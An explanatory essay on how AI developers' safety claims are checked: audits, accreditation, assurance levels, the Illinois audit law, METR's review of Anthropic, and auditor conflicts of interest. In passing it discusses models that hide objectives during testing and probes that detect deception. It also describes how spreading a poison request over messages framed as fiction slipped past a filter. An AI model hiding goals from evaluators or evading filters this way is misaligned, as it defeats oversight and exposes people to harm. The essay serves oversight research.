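# Checking AI Safety Claims: Verification by Peers, Users and Stakeholders alongside Accredited Audits

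## Safety claims and the people who can check them

When OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other AI developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes how the model behaved in tests, which risks they found and what they did about them. Readers outside the company are left to ask who can check the developer's claim that its model is safe.

The developer knows the most about its system, but it also has the most to gain from a favourable answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside assessors may have no conflict of interest and still lack the access they need to judge the risk. One remedy is the accredited audit, in which experts from an outside body examine the company after a recognised authority has confirmed that body's competence and impartiality. Another is to rely on people who already have a stake in the product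 or work in the same trade: rival developers, users, employees, people affected by the system, and watchdog groups. The choice has become a practical one because several US states have passed laws on AI audits, and six technology companies have agreed, under an accord with the White House, to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

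### Four kinds of claim

A safety claim is a statement that could turn out false. "Our model is safe" is too vague to check, because no observation would settle it. Developers make safety claims about how a model behaves, how well its safeguards work, what the company's staff did, and what has gone wrong.

A claim about behaviour concerns what the model produces when someone gives it a task. The evidence is a record of inputs and outputs, and anybody with an account can gather some of it. The developer holds the rest: unreleased versions, versions with little safety training, and the model's internal computations. How much the record proves depends on the claim's wording. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability, or that its bias stays within a stated bound,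 but not that it has no hidden objective. A model that conceals such an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. To check for hidden objectives, they want evidence from inside the model, for instance from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations. They concede that such methods are not yet mature enough to settle the matter alone. They call a claim "fragile" if it goes beyond its evidence or if no independent party can reproducibly check it, though such a claim may still be true.

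A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a system from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with making a poison. The filter may catch a request that the model behind it would answer, so a tester needs to try the system with the filter on and again with it off. Any user can try it with the filter on, but only the developer can arrange a test with it off, and only the developer has the logs that show how often the filter fired and on what settings. A small change to a filter's threshold can put last month's test result out of date, a problem that Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry association, acknowledges in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that even expert teams may overlook new methods of attack, and that the most dangerous ones might surface only after release, when many different people probe the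 system.

Claims about internal procedures cover which safety tests a company ran, when it ran them and who approved the release. Many developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they will test for and the protections they will add if a model crosses a threshold. The finished product gives almost no sign of whether staff followed the framework. The evidence consists of dated test logs, approval emails, board minutes, records of computing use and interviews with staff, and nearly all of it is held inside the company. It is hard to make sure the evidence covers every model, because a large developer has many at once, including research versions and tools that only its own staff use. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can be right about the best-known model and miss a riskier one at the same company.

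The last kind of claim is about incidents, meaning events in which a system caused harm or came close to it. The developer's log contains only the incidents that reached the company. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) separates "upstream" information, which the developer holds about how it built and tested a model, from "downstream" information about what happens in use. The organisations and people who use the system have the downstream information, and often nobody collects it, so a developer could state in good faith that it had reported every incident and be wrong. Organisations that use AI can in turn lack information that the developer holds. Kalkar and colleagues recount how Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside developer for data about its own algorithmic system.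 When the state's Auditor General asked for that data, the agency failed to supply it credibly, completely or on time, which hampered later audits.

Safety claims also differ in whether they concern the past or the future. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this sort of work, reserves "verification" for claims about events that have already happened and uses "validation" for claims about future use, where it confirms only that the claim is plausible. Someone with the full record could in principle settle claims about procedures and past incidents. Claims about behaviour and safeguards usually cover requests that nobody has typed yet, so a test supports a forecast with some margin of doubt. Writers on AI tend to use "verification" for both.

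### First, second and third parties

The ISO/IEC vocabulary also sorts checks by who carries them out. In a first-party check, the organisation that makes or supplies the product does the checking itself. Investors in the product and outside consultants whom the company controls also count as first parties. In a second-party check, the checker has a user's interest in the product, as a buyer, a consumer group or a regulator that acts to protect the public does. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no user interest in the product. When a developer's own staff test a chatbot, that is a first-party check. A hospital that tries the chatbot before buying it performs a second-party check, and a laboratory that will neither sell nor use it performs a third-party check.

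A supplier's formal statement that its product meets the requirements is a "declaration", and a third party's is a "certification". ISO/IEC has no term for such a statement from a second party, which may reflect how little formal weight users' judgement has carried.

AI researchers often use terms such as "third party" differently from ISO/IEC. Under ISO/IEC, an accounting firm that a developer pays to examine its safety tests is a third party, so long as the developer does not control its work. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the European Union, calls such a firm a second party because it has a contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it an "external" auditor and uses "third party" for people the company did not hire, including regulators, journalists and non-profits. According to *Outsider Oversight* (2022),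 some would deny that the firm provides external oversight, because the developer pays it. These usages reflect a real disagreement about whether control or payment makes someone an insider. Accreditation builds on the ISO/IEC sense, so that is the sense to assume in discussions of accreditation. "Third-party testing" in a system card could mean any of these arrangements, so a reader has to find out who hired the testers and who had the final say on their report.

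### What makes a check an audit

ISO/IEC defines an audit as gathering information and judging objectively how far something meets stated requirements, which exist before the work starts. In an external evaluation, an outside organisation tests the system but need not follow an audit standard or hold any accreditation. Suppose a laboratory reports that a model solved 40 of 100 hacking exercises. This evaluation does not establish whether that score is acceptable. An auditor would start with a rule, such as one that no model scoring above 30 may go on sale without extra safeguards, and check whether the company ran the exercises properly and obeyed the rule.

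Much of the outside testing that developers now describe is evaluation rather than auditing. The Frontier Model Forum lists three jobs for outside assessors and states that its account does not cover auditing. Assessors may confirm the developer's work by re-running its tests or reviewing its reasoning, test the same safety claim with their own methods, or design tests in a field where the developer lacks expertise, such as biology. In the third role, the assessor is more like a consultant than a checker, since the developer's claim is hardly in question.

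Older industries have stricter requirements for what they call an audit. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) names three conditions from aerospace: the auditor is independent and external, the process is traceable and follows a standard, and the evidence comes from the same level as the possible fault, so a fault of the whole aircraft requires a test of the whole aircraft. Practices called AI audits often don't meet these conditions. The paper reviews 58 works on audits that extend beyond the model to the system around it, and nearly two-thirds proposed or conceptualised an approach rather than applying an existing one.

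*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) also requires auditors to have formal access to the system. By that standard, a reporter who discovers from outside that a hiring tool disadvantages women has not audited it. But people whose work counts as auditing do not necessarily find more. *Outsider Oversight* says that journalists, academics and non-profits have played a critical part in exposing the weaknesses of AI systems, although their work is not conventionally considered auditing.

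Accreditation is an authorised body's attestation that an organisation is competent, impartial and consistent in a specific kind of checking. A firm accredited to audit information security gains no standing from that to judge tests for biological weapons risk. Being outside the company doesn't make an organisation accredited either. A university group may do excellent work without any authority ever having examined how it works, and outside checkers in AI safety usually haven't been examined in this way. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described accreditation standards as being at an early stage, and in November 2026 Kalkar and colleagues were still calling accreditation bodies "nascent".

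### People with a stake or a similar trade

In peer review, organisations that do the same kind of work check one another. The term here does not mean the refereeing of journal articles. Rival developers build the same kind of system and know where it tends to break. Users have less expertise but are far more varied. User-run testing includes organised searches for faults as well as faults that people find by accident while using the product, but it can examine only the released product, and only from the outside. Employees can see what happens inside the company. They may know that a test never took place or that a manager overrode the result, but they depend on the company for their pay.

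Some people who have evidence about a system have never used it. A job applicant rejected by a screening model knows the outcome but usually not the cause. Watchdog groups, including non-profits and newsrooms, can collect many such cases and look for a pattern, but they have no right to enter the company and inspect its records. Verification is stakeholder-run when employees, customers, harmed outsiders or groups acting for them design or carry out the checks.

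Some of these people fit the ISO/IEC scheme better than others. Users and consumer groups are second parties. An employee who acts against the employer's wishes doesn't clearly fit any category. Read literally, the scheme would count a rival developer as a third party, since it is independent of the supplier and has no user interest, even if it stood to gain from a bad result.

### Reliability and independence

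A reliable verifier rarely misses a real fault or reports one that does not exist. Independence is a separate property. An independent verifier can choose what to examine and report what it finds, and it has nothing to gain or lose from the result.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 10 of which are harmful. The developer's trained staff are reliable, finding nine of the ten and wrongly flagging one harmless answer, but they aren't independent, because their manager decides whether anyone outside the company hears what they found. A volunteer with no tie to the company can publish whatever he likes, but he finds three of the ten and wrongly flags 20 others, so most of the answers he reports as harmful will be harmless.

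Low error rates can still mislead when faults are rare. Seth and Sankarapu cite linear probes that caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. If one answer in a thousand were deceptive, 100,000 answers would include 100 deceptive ones, and such a probe would catch at least 95 of them. It would also flag 999 honest answers, or roughly ten false alarms for each real find. Brundage and colleagues mention another measure, inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. High agreement is reassuring only if the auditors do not all miss the same faults.

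ISO/IEC uses "independence" for freedom from another's control and "impartiality" for objectivity about the outcome. By these definitions, the rival developer is independent but not impartial. Pressure can also come from outside the company under examination. The US government's centre for testing AI is separate from every developer, but its officials were recently told to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and this raised doubts about its independence too. Pressure can also arise without orders or money. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff, so the two groups often share friends, professional networks and assumptions about which risks matter.

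Better access can make a verifier more reliable but less independent. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing outside evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges. Those evaluators should see far more than a user does. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over what the evaluators may publish already threaten their independence.

### Three claims to check

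Larkfield, an invented developer, illustrates these distinctions. It sells access to a general-purpose AI model, and its engineers use newer models that it has not released. It has published three safety claims, one about a safeguard, one about its procedures and one about incidents.

- Claim A: the safeguard fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful requests.
- Claim B: every model passed the tests in Larkfield's published safety framework before release and before internal use.
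- Claim C: Larkfield reported every serious incident within 72 hours.

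## How an accredited audit works and what it can establish

An audit is well suited to Larkfield's claim B, that every model passed the tests in the company's safety framework before release and before internal use. The company has already written down the rules, and the evidence consists of records of past events. Suppose Larkfield hires an accredited firm to audit the claim for one calendar year.

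### From the scope to the published opinion

The firm and the company first agree on which models, teams and dates the audit will cover. If Larkfield limits the audit to the models it sells, even a truthful report will leave out the unreleased ones. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They list four groups of risks to cover: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. One audit may cover only some of these, as long as other audits cover the rest.

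The criteria are the requirements the auditor holds the company to. If Larkfield's framework calls for "adequate testing", the auditor has to turn that into something checkable, such as a signed result for each listed test, run on the final version and dated before release. A company that writes its own criteria can also choose tests that are easy to pass. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let auditors define their own measures and have them compare the company with regulations and industry best practice as well as its own promises.

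The auditor then needs access, which could extend to the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff, depending on the audit's scope. Companies worry about leaks, so Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive for the auditors to see directly, though someone would then have to check that system.

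Larkfield may have trained 60 model versions during the year, too many to examine in full, so the auditor picks some at random and asks for their test records. If staff skipped the tests for six of the 60, a random sample of ten would miss all six about 32 per cent of the time, and a sample of 20 about 8 per cent of the time. Both figures assume that the list of 60 is complete. A model that Larkfield left off the list can't be selected, so a careful auditor compares the list with the company's computing records. Training a large model uses a lot of processor time, which is hard to hide from an auditor who can see the computing bills.

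Interviews can reveal what the records omit. An engineer might mention that the team changed the model after testing it. The auditor would then look for the dates of the tests and the change, since one person's memory is weak evidence. For a few models, the auditor can also repeat the tests on archived copies. If the new scores differ widely from the recorded ones, the records are less trustworthy even where they are complete.

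Before the report is final, the company sees a draft and can correct factual errors. If the auditor has confused two versions with similar names, for example, Larkfield can produce the right log. The company may also press for gentler wording. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, with protection against undue influence on the conclusions. One simple protection would be to record every change made after the company saw the draft.

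The auditor then gives an opinion. Financial auditors distinguish two strengths of opinion, and the distinction also works well for AI safety claims. With "reasonable assurance", the auditor states that the claim is correct in all important respects. With "limited assurance", which takes less work, the auditor states only that they found nothing to suggest the claim was wrong. An auditor who finds exceptions can name them in a qualified opinion or, if they are serious enough, reject the claim. An auditor who could not get the evidence can decline to give an opinion. Claim B contains the word "every", so a single untested model makes it false. But an auditor who judges claims "in all important respects" might treat that model as minor, which is a good reason to read the list of exceptions as well as the opinion.

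The full report usually goes to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator. The public may get a summary or a redacted version. For outside readers, the description of the audit's scope can matter as much as the auditor's opinion, because it shows which models and records the auditor did not examine.

### Who checks the auditor

Larkfield's customers can't easily tell whether the audit firm is any good, so accreditation is meant to settle that for them. The most relevant standard is ISO/IEC 42006:2025, which sets requirements for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run some part of its work, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets out what one for AI should contain. ISO/IEC 42006 builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems,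 by adding rules specific to AI, for example on what auditors must know.

The audit firm examines Larkfield. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, examines the audit firm by reading its files, checking its auditors' training and watching them at work, but does not repeat its audits. Accreditation bodies must meet their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and people from other accreditation bodies check whether they do. Under the arrangement that the International Accreditation Forum set up, a team of these peers visits the candidate, observes its assessors and reports to the other members, who decide whether to recognise its accreditations. A 2008 EU regulation makes such peer evaluation compulsory for national accreditation bodies.

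Accredited audits therefore depend on peer review, because accreditation bodies evaluate one another. Anyone who rejects peer review as too cosy for serious use must also object to the current accreditation system. Accreditation bodies have reason to be strict, since a lax member lowers the value of everyone's certificates, but they also have reason to be lenient, since each evaluator will be evaluated in turn. EU law forbids national accreditation bodies to compete with one another, which removes a source of trouble that remains when rival AI developers review one another. Shared ignorance is harder to remove. If none of the accreditation bodies employs people who understand frontier models, they can all approve one another's procedures and still accredit auditors who miss the main risks.

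Brundage and colleagues instead propose putting a non-profit "auditor of auditors" at the top of the chain. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The non-profit could take away an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to the non-profit's standards.

A bigger limitation of ISO/IEC 42006 is that it covers audits of management systems. A certificate issued under it means that the company has suitable procedures for managing AI and follows them, not that a particular model is safe. Larkfield could have a careful procedure for testing its filter, assign a responsible manager, review the results each quarter and still sell a filter that fails on one harmful request in 1,000. Claim A would then be false by a factor of ten, but the certificate would still be valid.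 The certificate is better evidence for claim B, because an auditor of the management system checks whether staff follow procedures. But the auditor assesses the company against ISO/IEC 42001 and looks at a sample, so the audit does not establish that every model passed every test in Larkfield's own framework.

The organisations best known for testing frontier models mostly work outside this chain. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still urging the field to create an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with tiers and endorsements for specialities. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, offers other grounds for trust. It publishes its conflict-of-interest policy, is funded by donations and promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove, though AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. In principle,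 an accreditation body could apply ISO/IEC 17025, the general accreditation standard for laboratories, to tests of AI models. For now, much of the experience in probing models belongs to groups without accreditation, which tends to be held by firms that examine procedures.

Some newer products try to combine an examination of a company's controls with technical tests, including a service announced by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. The service pairs an established controls examination with quarterly technical tests of the company's agents.

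### Levels of assurance

An audit based on a year inside a company should carry more weight than one based on two weeks of reading its documents. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show such differences. At higher levels, the auditor has more access to private information and has to take less on the company's word.

AAL-1 corresponds to the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as the starting point for frontier AI in general. They set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company. At AAL-3 the auditor makes still fewer assumptions and examines all relevant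 systems and processes. The auditor can rule out deception by the company on any significant matter only at AAL-4. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and trial audits to make them so.

For claim B, an auditor at the lowest level might read Larkfield's test log for its best-known model and accept it as genuine. An auditor at AAL-2 would also ask about the other models, talk to the staff who ran the tests and compare their accounts with the log. If several employees had agreed to forge the log and rehearsed the same story, the AAL-2 auditor might still miss the forgery, but an AAL-4 auditor would have to be able to detect it.

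For now, an outside audit relies on the developer being broadly honest. Auditors can catch carelessness, wishful reasoning and small evasions, and they may catch a lie through luck or persistence. After an early review of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, METR acknowledged that its own practices at the time would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them.

Configuration drift can make an audit finding misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding expire when those conditions no longer hold. Slow-moving matters such as governance would get a thorough periodic examination, a new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor the parts that change quickly.

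### What Illinois requires

Illinois is the first US state to require large AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year. The requirement comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The act passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it on 6 July.

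The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first meets these thresholds, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may choose and pay its auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result.

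The act gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviation and the reason for it, and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain the methods used, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a copy of the report, redacted where necessary. The redacted copy also goes to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

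A company that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing by the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026). Those sums are small for companies of this size.

The act does not require the auditor to be accredited. It refers instead to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few standards or practices are generally accepted for the safety of frontier models. A court or the attorney general may eventually have to decide what the phrase means. Until then, two auditors could interpret it quite differently.

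The audit also covers only compliance with "this Section" of the act, which is section 10. Some summaries, including the one by Levi and colleagues, describe an audit of compliance with the whole act. Section 10 covers the developer's safety framework, its public reports on new models and its statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours is in section 15, so Larkfield's claim C, about prompt reporting, would fall largely outside the compulsory audit. The auditor might still consider it, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to such incidents, and the company must follow its framework. Claim B falls much more clearly within the audit's scope. The framework must cover the review of risk assessments before a company releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, so the auditor can check whether those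 reviews took place.

Two California bills of 2025 dealt more directly with auditors' official status. As introduced, SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also receive reports of auditor misconduct from the public. With enrolment, the public could see who is doing the audits, but enrolment would not by itself show that an auditor knows how to test a model.

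### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on an agreement with companies. In an accord of 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators. The accord set no dates. The companies agreed to the 31 December deadline for hiring auditors only that same month. By then they are also to form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

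Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Her example is a firm that helps design a company's safety controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then reports favourably on its own work. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of business relationships and independent review of assessors' quality, with accreditation "where appropriate".

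Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so she would profit from some of these rules. Her remedy therefore deserves caution, since accreditation could keep capable newcomers out of the market. Her description of the gap is easier to accept because it doesn't depend on trusting her. Under an accord that calls for "auditors or evaluators", an external evaluation could have no fixed criteria, and a company could satisfy the December promise by signing a contract. Desai also concedes that experience in auditing controls doesn't qualify a firm to judge every aspect of an AI system.

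Anthropic's choices suggest how broadly the term "independent evaluator" can apply. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as the company's evaluators, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It also states conditions for independence, including that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. These are sensible, but each signatory of the accord can write its own.

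### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows that an outside group with unusually good access can find out a lot, though little of it may reach the public. The work was an external evaluation, because METR was estimating a quantity and was not working to an audit standard. But part of it came close to an audit, because METR also checked a published claim against a threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

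METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may reach dangerous capabilities sooner than its precautions allow for. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The evaluators held about 15 interviews and studied employee surveys and internal figures on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

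METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It based this on an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

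Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been one jump and otherwise no change of pace. That account no longer fits once the unreleased models are included, and outside users, however many, could not have supplied the internal data on those models.

In an August report on the risks of its models, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". METR was able to read the private version. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, that version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report's numbers that one leading indicator implied an acceleration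 of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public sentence was arithmetically defensible, but it would have misled readers about how close the company was to that threshold, and only someone with the private report could have discovered this.

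The public cannot check most of METR's reasoning, though. Under the terms of the work, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

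These last rights are worth having. The Illinois act requires a developer to describe the nature of its redactions and justify them, as far as secrecy allows, but does not expressly entitle the auditor to tell readers how much the conclusion depends on the redacted material. Without METR's statement, readers might have taken the published index for the main evidence. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published figures. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. So another group of experts might have reached a different figure from the same files.

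An outsider has to decide how far to trust METR, and its record helps. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. An evaluator that has published unwelcome findings about the same company more than once is less likely to be withholding them. Still, this is trust in a particular group of people, built up over several reports. Accreditation is supposed to let readers rely on an auditor without knowing its history, but it can't yet do so for this kind of work.

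### Outside the scope, and outside the list of tests

METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, which have a clear right answer. It is uncertain how far it applies to messier work, where people often disagree about what a good result would be. Similarly, an accurate opinion on claim B covers only the models on the auditor's list and the year examined. If Larkfield's managers decide in January to skip the tests for an urgent release, the report on the previous year remains correct but doesn't help anyone who uses the new model. The signed opinion can then do some harm if customers take it as a judgement on the company in general.

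A longer list and more frequent audits would reduce these gaps, but failures that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. Criteria come from experience, so an auditor checks for kinds of failure that somebody has already met or imagined. Suppose Larkfield's filter catches requests for poison recipes in all 12 languages on the test plan, but lets them through when the user spreads the request over several messages about a detective novel. The auditor follows the plan, repeats the tests, finds the records in order and correctly reports that the filter passed. If nobody at Larkfield or the audit firm thought to test for this, the gap will stay open until somebody outside happens to try it.

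## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Some faults go unreported even though the auditor knew how to look for them. Larkfield chooses its auditor, pays the bill and can hire a different firm next year, and each of these powers can affect the report.

Suppose ten audit firms are equally good at finding faults, and all of them would discover that Larkfield's staff began using one model three days before finishing its safety tests. Five of the firms would call this a material deviation from the framework, and the other five would call it minor. If Larkfield chose a firm at random, the chance of the harsher verdict would be one in two. But its managers can first interview all ten, ask in general terms how they treat late tests, and hire one of the lenient five. The chance then falls to zero without anyone lying or changing their mind.

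Price also favors less thorough auditors, because a firm that plans to examine 20 models has to charge more than one that plans to examine ten, and Larkfield has little reason to pay the difference. During the audit, the auditor knows that an unfavorable report may cost it next year's fee. Larkfield's staff can offer an innocent explanation for each gap in the records, and the auditor decides how many to accept. After some years the strict firms have lost clients and the lenient ones have grown, so even a company that wants a strict audit has fewer firms to choose from.

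*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. This is only a correlation, but Duflo and colleagues tested the conflict of interest directly by changing who hired and paid the auditors.

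### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced a yearly environmental audit for industrial plants with a high potential for pollution. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

The system already had safeguards. The regulator certified every audit team and reviewed the certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose certification. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers before the study that the audits were unreliable. Plants also reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in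 the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants, all those in two industrial regions that the researchers found to be subject to the audit rule. They randomly placed 233 plants in a treatment group and left 240 under the usual arrangement. For the treatment plants they changed four things:

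- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

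The researchers also used the back-checks to measure true emissions. The college staff tested for the same pollutants at the same points with the same methods, typically about ten days after the auditor. Near the end of the second year, they made similar unannounced visits to a sample of the control plants so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles. In the back-checks, 59 per cent of readings were above it. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73 per cent falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant. In the treatment group the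 figure was 23 percentage points lower, at about 5 per cent. These are shares of individual pollutant readings, so they don't translate directly into a number of plants.

Lack of skill can't explain the gap. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups at once, and the same firm tended to report more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to it than at plants that had hired it.

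About six months after the last audits, the treatment plants' pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's. Part of that difference came from a few extremely high readings in the control group, and it shrank to 0.14 or 0.11 when the researchers capped the extremes, depending on the cap. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The researchers explain this pattern by how the regulator treated violations, which left plants slightly over the limit with little to fear from an honest report. The regulator cut off a plant's utilities or threatened closure in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

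Because the researchers tested the four changes as a package, nobody knows how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as the bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. Duflo and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that any single change would have been enough. If nobody checked the work, auditors could take higher pay without doing the job any better. If back-checks were the only change, auditors could still win the next contract through a reputation for leniency. Under random assignment alone, auditors on low fees would still have a reason to invent readings. The study may also have missed collusion between auditors and back-checkers, which could take more than two years to start.

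### Back-checks without an emissions meter

In Gujarat, a second team could repeat the measurement at the same pipe. Some parts of an AI audit allow a similar check. For Larkfield's claim B, that every model passed its tests, another auditor could re-examine a random fifth of the records the first one approved, or repeat a test on an archived copy of the model. But no instrument measures whether a model is safe, or whether Larkfield's framework lists the right tests. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic varied with the method of analysis, and no back-check could have settled which was correct. On such questions, a bonus for accuracy would reward auditors for predicting the back-checker's judgment, even if that judgment is wrong.

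One way around this is to create cases with a known answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. A public body could plant a fault in a test copy of a model, or delete a few results from a set of logs, and see which auditors report the problem. This would test auditors only on the kinds of faults the body thought to plant.

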